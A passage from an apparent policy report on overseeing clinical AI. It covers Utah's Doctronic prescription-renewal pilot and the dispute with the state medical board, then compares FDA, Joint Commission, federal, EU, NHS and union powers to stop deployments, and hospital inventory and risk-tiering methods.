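The step from Phase 1 to Phase 2 matters most, because from then on a patient can collect a drug before any doctor has looked at the renewal. Under the agreement, Phase 1 tracks how often the AI approves a request, how often the reviewing doctor agrees, and how often the renewal reaches the pharmacy. But the agreement sets no pass marks, so the office has to decide whether, for example, a doctor agreeing 85% of the time is good enough.

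The state has since tightened this step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 renewals in that group and with the office's approval. Doctors will therefore check rarely requested drugs in advance for longer. The office also says that a pilot ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate, but the signed Doctronic agreement doesn't contain one.

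Doctronic was still in Phase 1 in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the Phase 2 check as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal. Doctronic's online *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises the company's authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which the agreement allows only from Phase 2.

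### The letter and the reply

The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, as a guest at the March 19 meeting, where he discussed the pilot with the board.

A month later, on April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension "pending further discussion". They wrote that the board had learned of the pilot only once it was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected that a renewal is a medical decision, since somebody has to check whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without that check may spend months or years on outdated treatment. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before launch.

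Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the licensing division's director, answered on April 21 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They declined to suspend the pilot because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it went out. They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested a large number of changes, many of which went into the pilot. Both sides can be right, because the state had consulted doctors it had chosen but had not consulted the board.

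The two sides were also arguing about different phases. The board was worried about renewals without a doctor's judgment, which could begin only in Phase 2, while the state defended Phase 1. A suspension does little to protect patients as long as a doctor reads each renewal first. But that reason for refusing a suspension no longer applies once Phase 2 starts, and the state did not promise to get the board's agreement before then. It invited the board to review the data as they came in and to comment on future proposals.

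In a footnote, the directors objected that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote to ratify the letter at a public meeting on May 21, with two members present who had not signed it. Alan Smith, the board's chair, later described the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

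### What the objections changed

The state began changing the pilot within weeks, so Smith's summary is a little too bleak. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed criticisms that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had made in public. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the pilot's drug list. The state's own experts had kept flecainide when they removed several other drugs. The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a headache medicine.

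For three drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results on file, and a visit to a doctor at about 90 days. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

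Critics won a smaller concession on medical records. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or a hospital note stopping the drug. The office accepted that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats, but decided not to require access to the full record. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information, and by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their record or take a free video visit, and note the reason if they declined both.

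The office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But elsewhere the memo proposes laboratory tests for the anti-clotting drugs and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill, which are all on the list. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, the office later reported stronger requirements on records, clearer liability terms and an outside check of Doctronic's data.

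### How the pilot has performed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incident from Doctronic or the public. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits stopped the system from dispensing controlled substances. This is partly reassuring, but a prescribing system also has to cope with patients who lie or forget, an issue Smith raised with the board in May. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

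In the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of those recommendations and wanted more information on the rest, which went to a second doctor. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the 72, and neither accepted the remaining two or so. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered roughly nine of these referrals overly cautious.

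Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore raise the score but never lower it. A fair measure of agreement would also require second doctors to re-examine some of the renewals that the first had accepted. The state has started an independent review.

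For newer pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before doctors stop checking prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would meet that standard if the state counted the 97% figure, but not if it counted the 91% on which the first doctor agreed.

By Phase 3, doctors would review only 5% to 10% of renewals, and only afterwards, so they would never see most of the ones they might have questioned. Those renewals are not necessarily dangerous, since the doctors had asked for more information and the company rated the disagreements it reported in the early months as minor to moderate risk at worst. But Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the Phase 1 results will have come from a more cautious system than the one patients are using.

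### The medical associations and the new working group

In June the board invited outside groups to discuss the pilot. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 18, a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians, and that it has not written any for AI acting on its own. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association said her organisation does not believe AI should replace care. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started from "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

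The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had already backed the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). In July it went further, joining ten other organisations in a *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). They asked the federation to press medical boards in every state to oppose such systems until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. Like the board, these groups could object to the state's agreement but had no power over it.

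The board did get a regular place in the process. It set up an AI working group, which now meets with the office and comments on new proposals before the office approves them. The office had asked for help with about 40 proposals. But the group is still advisory. Slides from the board's side of the discussion, published by the State of Utah, describe it as making recommendations to the medical board, which itself only makes recommendations. The office has also said that outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

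In October the state approved three more health pilots, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). One covers refills and another covers care plans for pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the third, run by Nolla Health, lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne, though only for creams and similar treatments for adults. Doctronic's agreement does not allow first prescriptions, and in April the state had reassured the board that the company's system could not start them.

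The safeguards for the acne pilot are tighter. Two Utah doctors must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, the company needs the 95% agreement rate and no case in which the AI missed a condition that should have stopped it. After a severe adverse event, all prescriptions return to full review by doctors. The office credits such revisions to its clinical reviewers, the working group and the licensing division together, so it is hard to know how much the board contributed.

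Doctronic's first 12 months also ended in October. The office says that continuation is not automatic and requires its decision.

### Should the board have had a veto?

In its letter, the board asked only for a suspension and for medical review before launch. In May, two members asked the AI office to communicate with the board when it reviewed and tested pilots. Still, there is a good argument for giving the board more than a chance to be heard. The AI office has to protect the public and foster innovation at the same time. It needed a second signature, but this came from a division of the same department, whose head praised the state's approach to relaxing rules for AI companies in the news release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. ABC News reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

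There is also a good argument against letting the board block tests. The legislature created the office to find out whether old rules still make sense, and 12 of the board's 14 members are doctors or physician assistants licensed under those rules, so the board could refuse every test. These members know what can go wrong with a renewal, but they also have a professional interest in who may issue one. Refusing a test could also harm patients, because people who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The office cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year linked to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Difficulty with renewals accounts for only part of that, however, and the pilot hasn't been shown to help.

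A veto over the whole pilot would probably have given the board too much power. A vote on the move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 would have been much easier to justify. By then the board would have had results to judge, and the move removes the protection the state relied on in April. If the board had refused, patients would also have kept the service they already had, with a doctor checking each renewal first.

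### Would earlier consultation have been enough?

Earlier review could have caught problems with many of the details. The best evidence is flecainide, which the state's chosen experts kept on the list and members of the licensing boards objected to soon after they learned of the pilot. The liability terms were on a public website. The state had more than ten weeks between signing the agreement and announcing it, so it would have lost very little by showing the board both the list and the terms before the first patient used the service.

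Consulting the board first would not have settled Sutton's question of whether AI should renew prescriptions at all. If every renewal requires a clinician's judgment, removing two drugs from a list of 190 doesn't answer the objection. The board would probably still have objected, and the state could still have gone ahead. But the state would have had to make that decision knowing the objection, before anyone depended on the service.

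The Utah case applies only partly to hospitals, because a hospital can't waive licensing law and its AI committee usually works for the same executives who want the tool. Hospital reviewers also rarely have public minutes or reporters to publicize their advice, which may make it easier to ignore. But hospitals face the same problem when they launch a tool on the promise that a clinician will check everything it produces. Reviewers who can only advise should find out before launch when that check will end, what results would justify ending it, and who will decide. The Utah board had to raise its concerns after the state had signed an agreement that left those decisions to the AI office.

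## Outside bodies that can require, forbid or end a deployment

Utah's medical board had an opinion but no power to enforce it. Other outside bodies do have power over clinical AI, but few can directly switch off a tool in a hospital. Device regulators mostly act on the company that sells the tool, while accreditors and governments set duties and rely on the hospital to carry them out. Even a hospital under strict rules therefore needs someone inside who can stop a tool, because the outside body may be dealing with the vendor or may not hear of the problem until months later.

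### Which tools the FDA treats as devices

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from that definition. The agency's current reading of the exclusion is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to correct a version from three weeks earlier. A tool escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

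1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other, such as a test result or a radiologist's report.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

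Software that reads medical images, for example to find polyps or collapsed lungs, fails the first condition. The FDA also lists software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient data and alerts a clinician as a device, because a clinician who must act quickly has little time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to accept its output. Epic's sepsis score closely fits that description.

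Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device. That would include a telephone agent that tells callers whether they need to come in, although the agency has separate policies under which it does not regulate some patient software. A record summariser such as Scout is probably not a device, because patient summaries are among the functions that can meet the conditions for exclusion and Scout links each claim to its source. An ambient scribe that only writes up the consultation is probably not a device either. If it started suggesting diagnoses, it would have to meet all four conditions to stay excluded.

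The agency can classify two very similar products differently. In one of its examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies is not a device if it gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments from a similar database, but doesn't provide the reports or show the matches, is a device.

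The 2026 guidance also loosened one rule. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the agency has removed that language and now exercises "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means the software still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. A program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions can therefore be used on a ward without FDA review. The same is true of a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test. If it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours, the agency would still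 expect it to follow the device rules.

A hospital committee should therefore be careful when a vendor says that a tool "doesn't need FDA clearance". The tool may meet all four conditions, or it may be a device for which the agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements, a choice it can reverse. The vendor may also have interpreted the guidance in its own favor, since nobody has to ask the agency first and the guidance isn't binding on the vendor or the agency. The committee can ask the vendor to explain in writing how each function meets each condition. It needs to ask about each function separately because one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

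Tools that hospitals build for themselves fit this system badly. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them like commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The rules for generative AI are also unsettled. On August 18 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The discussion paper creates no duties, and a hospital choosing a language-model tool this winter can't wait for the FDA to settle these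 questions.

### What clearance shows

Clearance lets a company sell a product for a stated use, but the public evidence behind it is often thin.

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1%) came through the 510(k) route, which is based on substantial equivalence to an earlier device and does not always require clinical testing. A company may claim equivalence even to a product that its maker has voluntarily recalled. Only 22 devices took the De Novo route, where the company has to show that a new kind of device is itself safe and effective, and two went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

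The public records contained a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). Another 218 had no such study, according to their submissions, and for 180 the submissions didn't specify. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised and another 41 were prospective, meaning they followed new patients. At least 193 used existing data, and the records gave no design for the other 259. Only 145 reported results by sex and 117 by age, so a children's hospital or geriatric ward would often find nothing about its own patients.

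Another review scored 1,012 FDA device summaries, through December 2024, on whether they disclosed 17 kinds of information about how a model was developed and how it performed. Liu and Liu note that the average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by less than one point after the agency issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

Both reviews measured only what is public. Liu and Liu caution that a study's absence from the records does not prove that the company never did one, and the FDA may well have seen more than it published. A study the vendor has not released is not much more useful to a hospital than no study, so it is worth asking for before signing. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked instead for registered trials, and could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to one of any kind, including 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

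One practical benefit of device status is that hospitals must report serious harm. Federal rules require a hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death that a device may have caused, and to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury within the same period. This duty does not cover tools outside the device definition, so people outside the hospital may never learn of a harmful error by a summariser.

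### What a recall does

In device law, a recall is any removal or correction of a product that breaks the FDA's rules, so a recalled product isn't always returned. For software, the correction may be a patch, a new warning or a letter to customers. Companies start most recalls themselves. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. Although this order goes to the manufacturer and not the hospital, it is the closest the FDA comes to switching off a tool in a hospital.

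*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counts 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events. Seventy-nine events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, which suggests that faults that the premarket evidence missed are emerging in early use. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

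In Windecker and colleagues' smaller count of 43 recalled devices, 30% had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of those still available. Untested devices may fail more often, but some of the difference probably comes from faults in hardware such as pumps and scanners, since two-thirds of the recalled products combined software with hardware, compared with a quarter of the others.

A recall also depends on hospital staff acting on the notice, unless the vendor runs the software on its own servers and can turn it off itself. If the software runs on the hospital's systems, staff must find out where it is running and whether the correction has been installed. A hospital that ignored a notice would usually be sued by an injured patient before the FDA took action against it, because the FDA's main enforcement tools (warning letters, seizures and court injunctions) are aimed at those who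 make and sell devices.

### The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has far more regular contact with them than the FDA does. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group led by clinicians that includes industry. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarise its seven elements:

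- policies and a governance structure with the right mix of expertise, reporting to the hospital's board
- patient privacy, with disclosure of AI use and consent where relevant
- data security
- continuing checks on performance after deployment, more often for tools closer to patient care
- voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent organisations
- assessment of risks and bias, including tests on local data
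- training for staff in their own roles

The guidance covers more kinds of tools than device law does, since a hospital would apply it to scribes and summarisers as well as image readers. It also covers a tool's whole life. But its governance element concerns who sits on the governance structure and what it oversees, and leaves its authority open, so a hospital could probably meet it with a committee that only advises.

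Much of the rest depends on words such as "appropriate" and "relevant". Patients should hear about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate", so each hospital has to decide when to tell them. Palmieri and colleagues point out that surgeons don't ask for consent for each scalpel they use, and ask whether every radiology report now needs a disclaimer.

Hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring the guidance. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote in December 2025, the Joint Commission had not added it to the accreditation requirements that hospitals must meet to bill insurers. The Joint Commission had said that a voluntary certification programme would follow, so a hospital that failed or never applied would lack the certification but could still bill Medicare. Another organisation, URAC, already accredits health care AI, but the Joint Commission does not require that accreditation.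 Gaikwad (2026) describes going through URAC's process in *Under the Microscope*.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Judges hold hospitals and doctors to a standard of reasonable care, and guidance from a reputable body helps define what is reasonable. Palmieri and colleagues expect doctors to defend themselves by citing this document to argue that checking the AI was the hospital's job. A small hospital may lack the staff to test a tool and so fall short of the written standard, although a court may take its resources into account.

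They also ask why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same evaluation. Hospitals don't assess a doctor's basic competence from scratch, because state licensing agencies have already done so. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms similarly. The Biden administration agreed with the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics worry that a coalition with so many industry members would protect the dominant vendors.

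Shared testing would save a lot of work, and small hospitals would benefit most. Hospitals would still need local checks, though. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, and a central laboratory couldn't have found them without those hospitals' data.

Palmieri and colleagues attribute part of the federal gap to the FDA's choice to focus enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop. Even there, the FDA has shown restraint. For example, it signalled that it would not intervene in Utah's prescription pilot.

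### Federal hospitals and memorandum M-25-21

Hospitals run by the federal government work under a much stricter rule. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on April 3, 2025, lets agencies keep using "high-impact" AI only if they follow a set of minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that medical uses such as diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment are high-impact.

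An agency using a high-impact AI tool must test it under realistic conditions before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the tool, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to implement and document these practices. If a tool does not comply, the agency must stop using it until it does.

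That stop rule covers tools already in use, and most of the hospital committees described earlier seem to lack one that does. It has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular tool after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to track and reassess waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary. Small pilots of limited duration can also go ahead without following all the practices. The agency may also decide in writing that a use on the list of those presumed to be high-impact isn't high-impact.

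At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest integrated health system in the country, the department itself has the power to require, forbid or end a deployment. A veterans' hospital may have its own AI committee, but the chief AI officer in Washington decides whether a tool gets a waiver. One named official can therefore either end a deployment or excuse it from the rule, which makes responsibility clear. However, the department is applying the rule to itself, and although the budget office monitors it, there is no fine if it applies the rule incorrectly.

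In January 2026 the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, warned in a preliminary memorandum that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The administration had authorised general-purpose AI chat tools that clinicians could use with patient information. The inspector general found that the officials responsible for the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety, but did not report that a chat tool had harmed a veteran.

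The case also shows a weakness in the federal definition. A clinician who uses a chat tool to draft a note or think through a diagnosis is supposed to check the output, so an official can argue that it is never the "principal basis" for a decision. On that reading, the minimum practices don't apply to a tool that thousands of clinicians use every day. The inspector general can publish findings and recommend changes, which tends to draw Congress's attention, but can't order the department to turn anything off.

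### The European Union's duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires a hospital to suspend use of a high-risk AI system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital doesn't need proof of harm or an order from a regulator to do this. It must also inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. Article 26, which sets out these duties for organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers"), also requires them to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

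High-risk systems include most AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and systems that triage emergency patients. An ordinary AI scribe probably would not count as high-risk. A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, each country decides how far to fine public bodies, which include most hospitals in much of Europe.

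None of this applies to AI medical devices yet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it would apply to them from August 2, 2027, and to separately listed uses, such as emergency triage, from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than August 2, 2028 for devices and December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. A further proposal, in December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the deployer's duties do not directly apply. A European hospital that wants a duty to suspend would be wise to write one into its own rules now.

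The older Medical Device Regulation still applies. It lets national authorities restrict a dangerous device or have it withdrawn or recalled, much as the FDA can. These authorities usually act against the manufacturer.

### England's clinical safety officer

England regulates the hospital's side of deployment through DCB0160, a general health IT standard written before the current wave of AI. The 2018 version applies to NHS organisations that deploy or use health IT systems, and a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. DCB0160 applies whether or not the software is a medical device, so it can cover an AI scribe that device law would not.

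Before the system goes live, the organisation has to identify what could go wrong and record it in a hazard log. For Dora, the telephone agent, one hazard would be that the software misunderstands a patient who describes worsening vision and doesn't pass the call to a clinician. The team estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then explains this judgement in a clinical safety case report. The work continues through updates and the system's removal.

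A clinical safety officer oversees all this. The officer must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management, but senior management authorises the deployment. The officer's power falls short of a veto but is much greater than an advisory board's, because the hospital can't go live and comply with the standard without a safety case that the officer will sign. A chief executive could still go ahead, or look for a more agreeable officer, but would be breaching a mandatory NHS standard with a written objection on file.

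The standard has no penalty of its own, and some organisations ignore it. In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned that AI scribes that did not meet NHS requirements were widely used, and that organisations using them could be liable for the consequences. These tools can be free or cheap, and a doctor can start using one on a phone long before a safety officer knows about it.

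### Staff agreements

Employees and their unions are partly inside the health system and partly outside it. They work in the hospital, but a signed agreement gives them rights that management can't withdraw alone. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at Kaiser Permanente, HCA Healthcare and Mayo Clinic now shape AI investments and tool design.

The wording of a union agreement determines whether workers can block a deployment or only influence the decision. A clause promising notice lets them prepare, while a seat on the AI committee gives them a voice and perhaps a vote. If a clause forbids go-live until both sides agree, the union can stop the tool. Other clauses protect a nurse who overrides an alert or objects to following it. This protection is valuable for that nurse's patient, but the tool continues to issue alerts for other patients.

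A unionised American hospital generally has to bargain over changes to working conditions, even if the union contract doesn't mention AI. If management breaks an agreement, the union can file a grievance, and an arbitrator may order the hospital to undo the change, though the process can take months.

German law goes further by giving a works council, the elected body that represents employees in a private company, a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. An ambient scribe that records how each doctor uses it could easily qualify. Management then needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board, and the council can ask a court to halt a system introduced without either. The right exists to protect employees from surveillance, so a council worried about wrong diagnoses would have to address them indirectly.

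The table compares these powers as they stood in December 2026.

| Outside body or rule | Tools it reaches | When it acts | Can it order a stop? | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Software that counts as a medical device, apart from devices it chooses to leave alone | Before sale; after reports of problems | Yes, by an order to the manufacturer | Warning letters, seizure or injunction, mainly against the company |
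| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Any AI in a hospital that adopts it | Throughout a tool's life | No | No loss of accreditation as of December 2025; possible weight in a lawsuit |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies, including the VA | Before deployment and during use | Yes; the agency must stop non-compliant use unless it grants a waiver | Scrutiny from the budget office, Congress and the inspector general |
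| VA inspector general | Any AI the department uses | Usually after deployment | No | Published findings and pressure from Congress |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | High-risk systems, including most AI medical devices | During use; for devices, from August 2027 as enacted, or later if postponed | Yes; the hospital must suspend use itself, and national authorities can also act | Fines, which may not reach public hospitals |
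| DCB0160 in England | Health IT in NHS organisations, whether or not it is a device | Before go-live, at changes and at removal | The safety officer can withhold sign-off; management authorises deployment | A breach of a mandatory standard, with no set penalty |
| Staff agreements | Tools that affect the work of the employees covered | Usually before introduction | Only if the agreement or national law requires consent | Grievance, arbitration or a court order |

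## Deciding which tools are reviewed, and how deeply

A committee can't veto a tool it doesn't know about, and the federal stop rule at VA has the same weakness. The department's inspector general issued a warning in January and a full report in June. The report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), found that field staff and programme offices in the veterans' health service develop and acquire AI on their own. They can consult the two central AI teams but don't need formal approval. The department had listed 227 uses of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says* (2026). Because formal approval isn't required, the list has probably missed some.

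### Tools that never pass through purchasing

New AI features from the record vendor bypass purchasing review, and some replace products that went through it. Bruce (2026) reports in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that technology leaders are dropping some AI tools because Epic has made them redundant. The new feature may do the same job as the old product, but it is a different model and needs its own review. IT staff can catch these features by reading the release notes for each update and keeping new AI features switched off until someone has registered them.

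Software that staff build themselves involves no contract. In *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), a product manager at Oracle describes how AI could help someone build an application in a day. A nurse who does this may understand the clinical problem better than any vendor but not know how to test the application or which data it is allowed to use. The hospital also takes on more responsibility than it may realise. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) warns that an institution may effectively become the legal manufacturer of a tool that its staff develop.

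Public chatbots take even less effort to use. A doctor can type a patient's history into one on a private phone, where the hospital's network controls don't apply. That makes a ban hard to enforce, so offering staff an approved alternative probably helps more. Chatbots are also moving into the hospital's own systems. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that ChatGPT for Healthcare now integrates with Epic's record. The IT department can at least refuse to switch on that connection.

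Departmental pilots can also bring in a tool without review. A vendor offers a clinic a free three-month trial, the clinic accepts, and nothing requires sign-off. The clinic likes the tool and keeps using it after the trial ends. A pilot on 50 patients may not need a full review, but the hospital should know that it exists and when it ends.

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, created a committee to act as a single "front door" for clinical AI. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) were confident that the committee knew about custom-built tools and large deployments, because those need help from IT. They acknowledged that it might miss AI inside a broader product that the vendor didn't market as an algorithm. They wrote this before health record vendors began widely adding generative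 AI to their products.

### The inventory, and making people use it

Joyce and colleagues want every health system to keep one searchable inventory of its clinical AI and to require staff to register every tool. The inventories they describe record:

- the vendor or developer, and the version in use
- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the conditions of use
- the data it takes in
- who is accountable for it
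- its approval status, known risks and monitoring arrangements

To be able to stop a tool, a hospital should also record where the software runs, who can switch it off at any hour, what staff will do instead, and when the approval expires. Each use should have its own entry, because a model that summarises charts can do very different kinds of harm when used by billing clerks than when used by surgeons. The list should include older tools too. UW Health put the ones that predated its committee through a shortened process.

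The IT department can make registration a condition of technical access, because if teams are only asked to register, the busiest will forget and a few will prefer not to. Each registered tool gets an inventory number, and without one IT doesn't create accounts for the tool, connect it to the patient record or turn on the vendor's feature. During the review, IT allows access only to a test system. After approval, IT allows access to the live system, and that access ends on the expiry date unless someone renews it.

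VA's experience with ordinary software suggests why the technical step matters. Department policy requires an approved security assessment before minor applications go on the network. In *All Reports*, VA OIG recommends that the department establish a way to enforce that policy. A hospital with a registration rule but no technical block could easily have the same enforcement problem.

### Sorting by risk

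The committee will receive too many tools to examine them all closely. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe around clinical AI, so each hospital has to devise its own way of sorting tools for review. They want reviews to depend on how severe a safety event could be and how likely it is. A workable method is to place each tool in a low, medium or high tier based on severity and likelihood, then use four other questions to decide whether to move it up.

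Severity means the worst harm that a wrong or missing output could plausibly cause in the intended use. Average harm is a poor guide because most errors by most tools cause no harm. Device regulators use a similar idea. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the software's role, from informing a decision to making the diagnosis.

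The likelihood of failure is harder to judge, because reviewers are mostly guessing until a tool has been validated locally. Published error rates help a little. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. That is about one potentially serious hallucination in every 150 sentences, so a hospital that produces thousands of notes a day could have many of them. If there are no figures for a tool, reviewers should assume it will fail fairly often.

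The depth of review should also depend on whether a clinician would catch the tool's error. A false alarm is easy to spot if the patient looks well, but a missed case is much harder because nothing appears on the screen. Joyce and colleagues warn that people over-rely on automated output and can stop assessing it critically. Deployment teams often say that "a clinician reviews every output", but this shouldn't lower a tool's tier until a test with deliberate errors has shown that clinicians find them.

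The number of patients matters because a model repeats the same mistake for everyone it scores, so it can affect many more people than one doctor's bad habit.

Reversibility has received more attention since health systems began using AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that governance should focus on what an agent can break, and that access controls should depend on whether the damage can be undone instead of on how sensitive the data are. By that standard, giving a drug needs tighter control than drafting a note, because staff can't take back a dose. The argument is a good one for actions, but sensitivity still matters because nobody can undo a leak of psychiatric records either.

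The last question is how much the tool may do on its own. Josephson gives the example of a tool that handles referrals. It might read the document, suggest a destination, place the referral in a queue or update the patient's record. Each is a different level of permission, and "automating intake" could mean any of them. There is no federal rulebook for AI agents. The American Medical Association's governance framework, released in October, is one of several efforts by industry groups to fill that gap, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*.

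In this method, a bad answer to any of the four later questions moves the tool up a tier. Averaging scores for all six questions instead could give a low score to a tool that might kill somebody, because it is used on few patients.

### Two invented tools

Suppose a hospital wants a scheduling predictor and a sepsis alert. The predictor estimates which outpatients will miss their appointments, so that clerks can double-book those slots. The alert uses vital signs and blood results to warn a nurse when an admitted patient may have sepsis.

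| Question | Scheduling predictor | Sepsis alert |
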